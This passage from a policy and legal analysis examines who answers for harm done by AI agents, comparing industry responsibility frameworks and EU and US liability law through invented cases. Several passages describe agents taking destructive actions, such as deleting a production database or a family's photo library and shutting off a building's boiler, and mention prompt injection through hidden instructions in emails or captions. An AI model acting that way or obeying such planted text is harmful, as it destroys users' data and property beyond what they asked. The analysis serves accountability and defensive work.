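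If the thief emptied a tenant's account, the tenant would not know which of four parties should pay. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) cites a simpler case, in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable in 2024, and the passenger did not have to work out which layer had failed.

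Tracing a failure through the layers also works only if a control failed. In a March submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person. The user means the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes those that fit either. The agent had permission to delete emails and no attacker was involved, so there is no failed control to trace. Someone could have added a confirmation step, but tracing doesn't show who should have, which is what the responsibility framework was meant to settle.

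### Two answers about tool calls

The framework gives the makers of agent kits a role of their own, "Agentic Platform and Framework Providers". Its main text and its appendix assign them different shares of the work on tools:

| Task | Framework provider | Application developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety controls around tool execution (main text) | Primary responsibility | Supporting responsibility |
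| Plugins and data connections (appendix) | Support | Accountable |
| Integration security (appendix) | Support | Accountable |

One way to reconcile these assignments is for the maintainer to build each control and the developer to decide how to use it. The Coalition for Secure AI divides the work this way for messages between agents, with platform providers supplying the controls and developers configuring them. Under this division, the maintainer of the contractor's kit would have to offer an approval step for tool calls, and the contractor would have to switch it on.

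This reading would not have settled the STDIO dispute, which was about a check the kit lacked. OX Security could cite the maintainers' "primary responsibility" for tool execution and their duty to ensure "framework security and sandboxing". Anthropic could reply that the appendix makes the developer accountable for integration security. The tables also have no row for choosing default settings, although AWS, Snowflake and LangChain made some of their most useful security changes by altering defaults.

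The framework has a column for each of four kinds of service: finished applications, managed AI platforms, agent platforms and rented infrastructure. In all four, a provider runs something for a customer. The examples of agent platforms include LangChain Enterprise and CrewAI Enterprise, but not the free kits with similar names. The framework also calls for an agent provider to supply a SOC 2 Type II report, which a group of volunteers is unlikely to have. In such a report, an auditor assesses how well a company's controls worked over a period of time.

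A free library on a rented server fits best in the infrastructure column, which makes the customer responsible for "frameworks" and "guardrails". The contractor would then be responsible for the security of the kit, although the description of roles assigns that responsibility to the maintainer. The summary table is also unclear, because its infrastructure column marks the application layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The framework defines "customer-owned" to mean that the provider offers no default controls, and "provider-managed" to mean that the customer inherits the provider's controls.

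A contractor can still use the responsibility matrix as a list of questions to ask before launch, but should write the answers into the contract if there is one. If there is only a free licence, the contractor should assume that nobody else has accepted responsibility.

### Accountability that moves with autonomy

The framework sorts agents into six levels of autonomy, adapted from a scale for self-driving cars. At the two lowest levels, a person carries out or starts each action, and the user or organisation is mainly accountable. At the middle levels, where people only approve plans or supervise, accountability moves to the application developer. At the two highest levels, where people handle exceptions or review results afterwards, the framework provider "assumes shared accountability with the application developer" for the agent's behaviour.

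This conflicts with the rule of one accountable party. The coalition could try to keep the rule by splitting behaviour into two components, with the maintainer answering for faults in the engine and the contractor for faults in the settings. But after a harmful action, it may be impossible to tell which fault caused it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of several agents that together wrongly approve a payment. The cause is hard to find because each agent makes part of the decision and the logs are scattered.

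Another exception is in a table of prompt types, which lists accountability as "Shared" for documents that an agent on a managed platform retrieves and passes to the model. An email with a hidden instruction probably belongs in this category, so under the framework no single party is accountable for one of the main routes of prompt injection.

The shift also gives deployers an incentive to supervise agents less. Suppose the property firm's employees tire of starting every action themselves and let the agent run unattended. The main accountability for the agent's behaviour would move from the firm to the contractor and the kit's maintainer, even though the firm made the decision. The framework limits this problem by keeping the organisation accountable for the agent's boundaries and for deciding when a person must step in. For fully autonomous agents, it also recommends contract clauses with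 the provider, but the user of a free kit has no such contract.

The coalition says its rule of one accountable party per control is meant "to prevent overlaps", while the Australian Signals Directorate recommends overlapping layers of security controls. The two are compatible if each safeguard against a danger has its own owner. For example, a maintainer could be accountable for making the framework block unknown commands, and the contractor for requiring a login on the settings page. Removing either safeguard to simplify the matrix would be a mistake.

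### One owner for the whole agent

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit group, released its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* on 22 June 2026. The model builds on the CSA's AI Controls Matrix, which divides 247 control objectives among five roles: cloud service provider, model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider and AI customer. The CSA acknowledges that it designed the matrix for AI services in general, and that agents raise further problems by delegating work, keeping memories and using other organisations' tools.

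The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) presents a new model that divides an agent into ten layers and assigns controls across them. It groups the layers into three areas, which cover infrastructure and knowledge, the agent's actions, and governance. The model also introduces an "Agent Owner", who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", and sets out chains of accountability for agents that delegate work to other agents.

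In the running example, the property firm is the natural Agent Owner. It would have to answer to its tenants even if the contractor had chosen the wrong setting or the maintainer had published an unsafe kit. This is much simpler for the tenants than choosing among four parties. The arrangement also removes the incentive to let the agent run unattended, because the firm would be just as accountable if it did.

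The drawback is that the firm may be the party least able to prevent the harm. It cannot inspect the framework or train the model, and a maintainer might feel less pressure to change a dangerous default if someone else is always held accountable for the result. The CSA's division of the 247 objectives partly addresses this by giving suppliers their own responsibilities. But the CSA cannot make law, so an owner's accountability is legally "non-delegable" only if a statute, court or contract makes it so.

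The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) also relies heavily on contracts and audits. Its *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers* include a control that requires independent audits at least once a year. Under its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*, auditors check that a customer's contracts state what audits its vendors must undergo. The contractor could ask a company that sells a mailbox connector to accept such audit terms, but the author of a free connector has signed no contract and may ignore the request.

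### Anthropic's layers have no assigned owners

Anthropic's submission to NIST divides an agent into the same four parts as its later policy post: model, harness, tools and environment. It argues that most security evaluation focuses on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage an agent can do after something goes wrong. The same prompt injection might do little harm in a closed environment with a few limited tools, but a great deal in one with stored passwords and access to many files.

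The layers describe where safeguards can go, but neither document says who is responsible for each one. The submission comes closest when it says that model developers have work to do on resistance to attacks, and that deployers can use established practices such as sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and logs.

Some readers have nevertheless treated the layers as a responsibility matrix. *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* (Pik, 2026) assigns responsibility for the model to its provider and for the other three layers to the deploying organisation. Pik's interpretation doesn't fit Anthropic's own products. Anthropic makes both the model and the harness of Claude Code, and its submission describes safeguards it built into the harness. A company that uses Claude Code chooses some of the settings, but Anthropic wrote the program that enforces them.

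### Government guidance on agents

Governments have also begun to publish advice on agents. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework in January 2026. On 1 May, CISA (2026), the American civilian cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance it wrote with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

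The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. Under that advice, the property firm should not give its agent access to tenants' bank details, regardless of who would be responsible for a leak. The advice is a useful check on responsibility matrices, because a company can assign every control carefully and still build an agent it should not use.

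The guidance is less definite about accountability. It tells organisations to "define legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies and to assign responsibility clearly for errors, but does not specify who should be responsible. An organisation can name the manager who must answer for the agent in an internal policy, but that policy cannot impose a duty on a framework maintainer who never agreed to it.

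NIST is at an earlier stage. On 8 January it published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Comments closed on 9 March, and Pik reports that NIST received 932. The request assigns no duties, but according to NIST (2026) the comments will inform voluntary guidelines. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Google asked for benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin was among those that proposed a public database of AI vulnerabilities. These measures would help people compare agents and investigate failures, but would not determine who is responsible for a failure.

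### Who vets a third-party server?

Suppose the contractor wants to connect a mailbox server by an author whom neither the contractor nor the property firm knows. The schemes divide the job of vetting it as follows:

| Scheme | Who does the vetting? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | The deploying organisation, with support from the framework provider and others | The application developer |
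| Cloud Security Alliance | Depends on how the control objectives divide the work among the five roles | The Agent Owner |
| Anthropic | Anthropic, for connectors in its own directory; otherwise whoever connects the server | Not stated |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Mainly the agent's developers and vendors | Whoever the organisation's own policy names |

The coalition's table marks the deploying organisation as "responsible" for plugins and the developer as "accountable". This is awkward for the property firm, which would do the checking while the contractor answered for it, although the contractor has more of the necessary skill. Chuvala, writing for companies that build their own applications on Claude, assigns every connected MCP server to the deployer. The problem does not arise for these companies because each is both developer and deployer.

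The coalition's eight roles don't clearly cover the mailbox server's author either, because none is for people who write tools. The closest is the data provider, whose duties concern the quality, origin and privacy of data rather than the safety of code. Anthropic sees a need for standards here, since it asked NIST to describe what "secure-by-default looks like for tool developers".

Of the four schemes, only Anthropic's describes a review that already takes place. Anthropic maintains a directory of reviewed connectors, lets users add others, and advises testing those in a sandbox before giving them access to real data. Like a safe default, a central review can protect thousands of integrators at once. It is also more realistic than expecting every small contractor to inspect a server's code. But the contractor would have to know how thorough the review was, and most servers will probably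 never be listed.

One review is not enough if the server can change afterwards. The six agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks. This works for a local server because the contractor can keep using the inspected version. But the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour at any time, and Anthropic warns that the agent cannot detect the change. The contractor therefore has to limit what a remote server can reach, as well as checking it at the start.

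The agencies illustrate this with an invented customer support system. An organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker later takes over the component, uses it to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A code inspection when the component was added might have found nothing wrong, but narrower privileges would have limited the damage.

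### The authors' interests and the lack of tests

The coalition credits companies including Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM with contributing to its framework, and its reviewers included staff of Google and Amazon. The framework does not consistently favour these companies, although as technology suppliers they benefit when a framework assigns more work to their customers. It makes model providers accountable for their models' susceptibility to prompt injection, a responsibility that Anthropic, Google and Meta could have tried to pass to developers.

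The framework may reflect its authors' experience more than their self-interest. Its template for a governance committee has an executive sponsor, plus a separate lead for each of the five layers. A large bank can fill those posts, but the property firm and its contractor may not have six people working on the agent.

The CSA sells training and certificate exams and runs a public registry for AI assurance, so it gains when companies adopt its controls. Anthropic asked NIST to put measurement and information sharing ahead of prescriptive technical mandates, which Anthropic might have to follow. Chuvala sells help with applying the coalition's framework, and Pik's company sells security products for the three layers that Pik assigns to customers. The six agencies have nothing to sell, but when a business follows their advice and does without a useful agent, the loss falls on the business.

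None of the four has published evidence that its scheme has worked in a real incident. The coalition claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents" but gives no example, and it recommends that companies test their assignments in tabletop exercises. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the CSA plans pilot assessments for a related annex to its controls matrix between January and June 2027. In a fair test, several people would apply the same scheme separately to the same incident and compare their answers.

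The PocketOS deletion shows where they might disagree. Under the coalition's framework, Anthropic was accountable for the model and had documented the relevant weakness. Anysphere, which made Cursor, was both framework provider and application developer. PocketOS was the deploying organisation, and its share of accountability depends on how closely its staff supervised the agent. Crane's account omits whether an employee had to approve each command. If approval was required, PocketOS was mainly accountable for the deletion. If the agent could run commands freely, much of that accountability moved to Anysphere.

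Railway could have limited the loss most reliably, but it fits none of the eight roles well. The coalition defines a platform provider as a company that supplies infrastructure or services for AI models, and in this incident Railway hosted an ordinary database.

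## European law on defective software and its components

European law can make companies pay for the harm an agent does, whereas industry groups can only recommend who should be responsible for it. From December 2026, the new Product Liability Directive gives people a right to compensation when defective software harms them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to secure their software before they sell it, and the AI Act requires some suppliers to help the companies that build on their tools. Under all three laws, a framework maintainer's legal responsibility depends heavily on whether it provides the framework for free and what it gains by doing so.

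### A family's photographs

In this invented case, a company sells a home assistant, an agent that runs on a small computer in the customer's house. The company built the agent on a free framework and included an MCP server, made by another firm, that manages picture files.

A mother asks the assistant to delete the blurred photographs from a holiday. The agent calls the server's delete tool but leaves the list of files empty, and the server treats an empty list as an instruction to delete everything. By default, the framework runs tool calls without asking for approval, and the company kept that default. The family loses 30,000 photographs and has no other copy. A data recovery firm charges €1,500 and recovers half of them.

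The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products first supplied commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) was meant to correct the original wording, "after 9 December". Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive. But if a later update substantially changed an older AI assistant, the law would treat the assistant as a new product from the date of the update, so the new rules would probably apply.

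The 1985 directive left room for doubt about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes that doubt. According to its recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, software is a product whether the customer installs it or reaches it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Liability does not depend on fault, so a claimant doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

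### What the family can claim

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The €1,500 fee is a material loss, and the family can claim all of it. If the family could have restored the photographs from a backup for free, they might have had no material loss to claim.

The loss of the unrecovered photographs is harder to compensate because most of their value is sentimental, and the directive leaves compensation for non-material loss to national law. A family might therefore receive something for its distress in one country but only the recovery fee in another.

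The directive doesn't cover data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately. If the mother is a photographer and one of the holiday pictures is in her portfolio, she can't claim for that picture. By contrast, the directive excludes physical property only if it is used exclusively for work. PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its deleted database, because it lost business records and because only natural persons have a right to compensation.

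The directive covers the destruction of data but not its disclosure, and it excludes privacy infringements and pure economic loss as grounds for a claim. If the property firm's agent sent tenants' bank details to a thief, the tenants would probably have to rely on data protection law or on national rules about negligence and contracts. Destruction and disclosure are the two main ways an agent can harm a consumer's data, and prompt injection more often leads to disclosure.

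### Proving that the assistant was defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers how people can be expected to use the product, which other products they can be expected to connect to it, and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. An assistant that erases a whole photo library when someone asks it to remove blurred pictures very likely fails this test. The company could not avoid liability by blaming the model, because a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

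A warning in the manual that the assistant "may delete files in error" would not protect the company from liability either, at least where the injured person is a consumer and the product itself is defective. According to the European Union's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

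If the assistant had asked "Delete 30,000 files?" and the mother had clicked yes, the company could argue that she was at fault, and a court that agreed could reduce or refuse compensation. She could reply that foreseeable use includes mistakes made through lack of concentration. Anthropic's experiment, in which most testers approved a dangerous command, would support her argument.

The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and most of the evidence is in the company's logs. The directive helps in several ways:

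- Once the family has made its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that an outsider can understand.
- If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
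- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company may rebut any of these presumptions, but in a case about AI, claimants do not have to explain how the system works or why it is hard to understand. This family might not need the help with complexity, since deleting every photograph looks like an obvious malfunction.

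### How the company and its suppliers share the bill

The assistant's manufacturer is liable for the whole product, including any defective component integrated "within that manufacturer's control". The company chose the MCP server and shipped it with the assistant, so it is liable for the server's mishandling of empty lists just as it would be for its own mistake.

The answer could change if the family had found the server in a public registry and connected it themselves. A manufacturer does not consent to a component just by making the connection possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. The family would then have to claim compensation from the server's author, or argue that the assistant itself was defective because its maker should have expected customers to connect faulty servers.

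Marketing can also extend a manufacturer's liability. In the legislators' example, a television is advertised with a video application that the buyer must download from another firm, and the television's manufacturer is liable for defects in the application alongside its author. By the same reasoning, a company that advertised photo management as a feature of its assistant would be liable for defects in the server that provides it.

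The server's author is also liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component. A component maker has a special defence if the defect in the finished product results from that product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. The author could hardly use this defence here, because no customer asked for the tool to treat an empty list as "everything".

A framework maintainer would have a better chance with this defence. It could point out that the company connected a delete tool, left approvals off and kept no copy of the pictures, which are all decisions about the assistant's design. The family's lawyer would reply that the framework itself was defective because it ran destructive calls by default. Courts have not yet had to decide what people are entitled to expect of a framework. The defence should generally be stronger for a framework with many possible uses than for a server with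 one job, for the same reason that LangChain has more excuse than OpenClaw for leaving choices to its users.

If several parties are liable, the family can collect the full amount from any of them. Whoever pays can then seek a share from the others under national law, with an exception for small software makers.

| Who made the server? | Can the family claim from its author? | Can the company recover its payment from the author? |
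|---|---|---|
| A large firm that sold it | Yes | Yes, as national law provides |
| A small firm that sold it, with a contract in which the company waived recourse | Yes | No |
| A volunteer who gave it away | Not under the directive | Not under the directive |

Such a waiver affects only the two businesses. No contract can limit what a liable party owes the family, so an "as is" clause in a licence is no defence against the family's claim. It is less clear whether a standard disclaimer in a free licence would count as a waiver that protects a small firm from the company.

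An attacker's involvement does not reduce the company's liability. If a stranger had hidden an instruction in a picture's caption and the assistant had followed it, the company would owe the same amount, provided that the vulnerability made the assistant defective. The company also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply a necessary security update. A court may reduce the compensation if the company offered a fix and the family negligently failed to install it.

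Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is unlikely to succeed when an agent deletes data or follows hidden instructions, because both failures have often been in the news, but it might work for a new kind of failure.

### When a free framework is outside the directive

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". If volunteers published the framework, the family has no claim against them under the directive, even if the framework caused the loss. The company that built the framework into the assistant pays instead, and it cannot recover the money from the volunteers under the directive, because the right of recourse applies only against parties that are themselves liable.

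The boundary between commercial and non-commercial supply is much less certain for a framework published by a company. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does requiring personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. But many companies publish a free framework and earn money from another product or service, as LangChain does with LangSmith.

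The closest official guidance concerns the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *CRA draft guidance* of March 2026 describes a company that publishes a free library for building user interfaces and uses it in one of its paid products. The company has not placed the library on the market as long as it does not monetise the library itself. But a free VPN application that lets users buy access to extra servers is on the market, because its publisher uses it to sell a service. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance of 27 July, reports that the Commission kept this distinction.

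LangChain's libraries look more like the free library than the VPN, since developers can use them without buying LangSmith. A kit that worked only with its maker's paid platform would be closer to the VPN. But the Commission's guidance is not binding and interprets another law, so a court applying the Product Liability Directive need not follow it. The directive covers goods that a business supplies for free in the course of its commercial activity, including those it gives away in a sponsoring campaign. The family's lawyer could argue that a free kit that advertises a paid platform is similar to such a giveaway.

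| Who publishes the framework? | Product Liability Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer, without monetising it | Outside | Outside |
| A non-profit foundation | Outside, unless it supplies the framework commercially | Outside the duties of manufacturers, but probably a "steward" |
| A company that does not monetise it | Uncertain | Probably a "steward" |
| A company that charges for it | Inside, if the framework counts as a product | Manufacturer |

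The last row is conditional because the directive's recitals exclude "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product. The European Commission concluded from this that a company which markets source code cannot be liable for it under the directive, although national law may still apply. Agent frameworks written in Python normally reach developers as source code, which the computer runs directly. On a broad reading of the exclusion, even a paid framework could therefore fall outside the directive.

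A narrower reading of the exemption is more convincing. The recitals list source code alongside e-books and media files as examples of information. They also describe software as able to become a component and cause damage "through its execution", which fits a framework running inside an assistant. Until a court rules on the point, it is uncertain whether a maintainer is exempt or an injured family has a claim.

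### Which states have adopted the new rules

An EU directive sets out what national laws must achieve, and each member state then has to pass its own. The deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs. Twelve states had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along. Seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

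If the family lives in a state that misses the deadline, they cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company. They would have to use existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible.

States may not make their rules stricter or more lenient overall, but they have some choices. Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumption that helps claimants in complex cases. Reed Smith doubts that the directive permits this, so the courts may have to decide.

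### Duties before anything goes wrong

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), sets security requirements that manufacturers must meet when they sell hardware or software. National authorities enforce these requirements, but the Act gives the family no right to compensation. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. Most of it takes effect on 11 December 2027.

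The assistant company would be a manufacturer under the CRA, with a duty to exercise due diligence on every component it obtains from others, including free ones. Depending on the risk, it might check whether:

- the component's maker has shown that it complies with the CRA, for example by displaying the CE mark;
- the component has a history of regular security updates;
- public databases list any known vulnerabilities in it;
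- the component passes further security tests.

In the photographs case, only further tests could have revealed the server's error. No database would list it until someone noticed it, and a good record of updates does not show how a tool handles an empty list. Checking the databases would have been more useful against the published flaws in LangChain or Flowise.

When a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the component's maintainer, address the vulnerability in its own product and, where applicable, share its fix. Maintainers should therefore get help from the businesses that profit from their work. Orrick notes that a manufacturer does not become responsible for a free component's own compliance with the CRA. But the finished product must comply in full, so in practice the manufacturer's position is nearly the same as if it were responsible for the component.

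Products must also be secure "by design and by default", as Steptoe's *CRA Countdown* (2026) puts it. In an example from the Commission's draft guidance, a product can communicate securely or insecurely, and the manufacturer should make the secure method the default and allow the other only where compatibility requires it. A company selling an agent would have trouble justifying a default that let strangers run commands, even if that default came from the framework. It is less certain that the CRA would require a confirmation step to prevent accidental deletions, because it covers cybersecurity and such deletions involve no attacker.

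Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. MCP's deprecation period is 12 months, so a company that sells an assistant in 2028 may have to maintain old protocol code long after the protocol's maintainers have stopped supporting it, or keep upgrading every assistant it has sold.

Since 11 September 2026, the CRA has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the first deadline is 24 hours, and the duty extends to products already on sale before the rest of the CRA applies. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026) notes that ENISA's reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer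 became aware of an exploited vulnerability. Manufacturers therefore need their own records to show that they met the deadline.

The CRA covers less software than the Product Liability Directive. It generally excludes software that runs only on the provider's machines, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) and Orrick both distinguish from software that users download. It does cover remote processing designed by or for the manufacturer if the product needs that processing to work. So if another firm independently developed the photo server and ran it on its own computers, the server would not be a product under the CRA, though it could still be a defective product under the directive.

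From December 2027, if the company broke a CRA requirement meant to prevent the damage the family suffered, a court would presume that the assistant was defective.

### Is the foundation behind MCP a steward?

The CRA created a category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that support free software without selling it. OpenSSF's *OSS and the CRA* (2025), a guide by the Linux Foundation's open-source security group, explains that a steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes sustained and systematic support for particular free software intended for commercial use. A steward also ensures that the software remains viable.

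An open-source software steward has light duties. The European Commission lists them as documenting a cybersecurity policy, cooperating with the authorities, and reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A steward that fails in these duties pays no administrative fine. Under the European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024), the policy should "foster" secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities by the software's developers, which is much weaker than a duty to ship secure software.

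The Linux Foundation seems to fit the definition of a steward for MCP's software development kits. Businesses build the kits into products they sell, and the foundation's Agentic AI Foundation hosts the protocol. The sustained support expected of a steward includes hosting code and governing a project. Linux Foundation Europe lists MCP among the projects it represents. OpenSSF says that it and the Linux Foundation are willing to act as stewards, and it offers to handle the legal complexity for projects that join them.

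The MCP specification is a document, so the duties probably apply only to the reference kits. Under the Commission's draft guidance, whoever publishes software and has primary control over its development and releases is responsible for it. Anthropic kept maintaining the kits after it gave MCP away, so if it also controlled their releases, it could have been their steward or shared the role.

OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* describes the Eclipse and Apache foundations as "very probably" stewards. Dw, a participant on an Eclipse Foundation mailing list, reads the category more narrowly and thinks that only a small group of mature organisations qualifies. The Linux Foundation would be a strong candidate even on that view, since it is among the most mature organisations of this kind.

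A steward needs a policy that encourages secure development, but nothing in its listed duties would compel it to change how a kit launches programs, as OX Security wanted in the STDIO dispute. If the makers of products such as LangFlow or Flowise sell downloadable software in the EU after December 2027, however, that software will have to be secure by default, even when the kit beneath it is not. European lawmakers have in effect agreed with Anthropic that product makers must act, and with OX that a safe default is needed.

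### Written agreements under the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the act.

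A home assistant that sorts photographs is almost certainly not high-risk. The property firm's agent might be, if the firm also used it to assess prospective tenants' creditworthiness. If it were high-risk, the contractor who built and supplied it would need agreements with the model company and with the firm that sells the mailbox connector. The contractor could use these, for instance, to ask how the connector handles hostile emails or to get notice before its behaviour changes.

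The framework would probably be exempt, because Article 25(4) does not apply to third parties that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so the publisher of an open-source model would still need an agreement. For an open-source framework, the contractor would have to work from the public documentation and its own tests.

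Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, or to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

### Objections from open-source developers and on behalf of consumers

When the Commission proposed the CRA in 2022, several free-software organisations warned of a "chilling effect" on open-source development, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*. They feared that people who gave software away would have to meet obligations designed for companies that sell it. Legislators responded by limiting the main duties to software supplied commercially and by creating the role of steward. Foundations might otherwise have been treated as manufacturers, according to a participant on the Eclipse Foundation mailing list (2025).

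That solution helps only projects that have a foundation. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that a steward must be a legal entity, and that most open-source projects have no company or foundation supporting them. CPANSec, the security group for an archive of Perl software, told the Commission that its community had no suitable organisation for the role.

An individual who doesn't monetise a project has no duties under the CRA and doesn't need a steward, but may still face commercial pressure. In the mailing list discussion, one person predicted that manufacturers would eventually take over or drop projects that have no legal body behind them. Due diligence could have that effect, because a company will find it easier to justify choosing a component whose maintainers publish a security policy.

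The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that give such projects only incidental support. A firm that occasionally lends an engineer to a framework may worry that it counts as a steward. The requirement of sustained, systematic support should exclude it, but a cautious legal department might still withdraw the engineer.

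The strongest objection is that lawmakers have moved responsibility to integrators without requiring them to pay for maintenance of the frameworks they inspect. The CRA allows for voluntary security attestations, which developers, manufacturers or public authorities can finance. The EU's open-source strategy also includes a planned Open Source Maintenance Instrument, which the Eclipse Foundation welcomes. If the funding is large enough, these measures would address the lack of money for maintenance more directly than a new duty for volunteers.

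Consumers also have grounds for complaint. The burden of proof stays with the claimant, although the manufacturer has the logs and the expertise. The European Union's legislators chose not to reverse that burden, and provided for disclosure of evidence and legal presumptions instead, to share the risk fairly. They excluded the loss of professional data from compensation to avoid too many lawsuits. Neither reason will satisfy a self-employed photographer who has lost a year's work and may be no better able than the family to bear the loss or investigate it.

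The gap is larger when the finished agent is itself free. If a non-profit project such as OpenClaw supplied the assistant outside any commercial activity, and a volunteer had written the server, the family would have no manufacturer to claim from under the directive. The exclusion makes sense for a component because the company that sells the finished product can pay, but here there is no such company. The directive allows states to use existing compensation schemes or create new ones, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody is held liable, but does not require them to.

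## American law on component makers, warnings and AI defendants

The United States has no general counterpart to the European directive. State law governs most claims over defective products, and judges have developed much of it case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises this case law in its Restatements. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) has force only where a state's courts adopt it, and some courts have adopted only parts.

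Suppose the property firm also lets its agent control the heating in its buildings. In January the tenant of flat 12 writes that the flat will be empty and its heating can be turned off. The agent turns off the boiler for the whole building, the pipes freeze and burst, and the water ruins a neighbour's furniture. The contractor built the agent on a free kit that by default runs every tool call without asking for approval, and did not change that setting.

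### Safer designs and warnings

Under section 2 of the Restatement, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant must normally identify the alternative design. The court then weighs the harm that design would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness, in a comparison similar to the cheapest-cost-avoider test.

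The neighbour could easily propose a better design for the contractor's agent, such as a heating tool that accepts only one flat at a time or asks an employee before shutting down a building. In a claim against the kit's maintainer, the neighbour could propose that the kit ask for approval before using any tool the developer hasn't marked as safe. The maintainer would reply that most tools are harmless, that the kit cannot detect that a tool call controls a boiler, and that users approve frequent prompts without reading them. The neighbour would need evidence, like LangChain's for its loading functions, that the safer default would suit most applications.

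A product is also defective under section 2 if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. The maintainer could probably meet this duty to warn by clearly telling developers that tools run without approval and advising them to add a confirmation step for actions with physical effects.

But under comment l to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, rather than rely on a warning that would leave much of the risk in place. In the Restatement's example, a garbage truck has a large sign telling workers to keep their hands and feet away from the compactor. A worker loses his balance on the back step and his foot goes in. He may still argue that the truck needed a guard, because the sign could not have stopped him from slipping. A contractor who overlooks a sentence in the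 documentation while working to a deadline makes a similarly predictable mistake. Comment l doesn't help the neighbour, however, if there is no reasonable alternative to the kit's design.

The experiments on warnings could help either side, depending on the claim. A claimant alleging failure to warn must show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm. Under Florida law, people lose such a claim if they did not read the product's warning label or if they already knew the risk. Evidence that developers overlook documentation therefore helps a maintainer argue that another sentence of warning would not have prevented the harm. In a design claim, the same evidence helps the neighbour argue that the kit needed a safer default.

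### When the maker of a part answers for the whole

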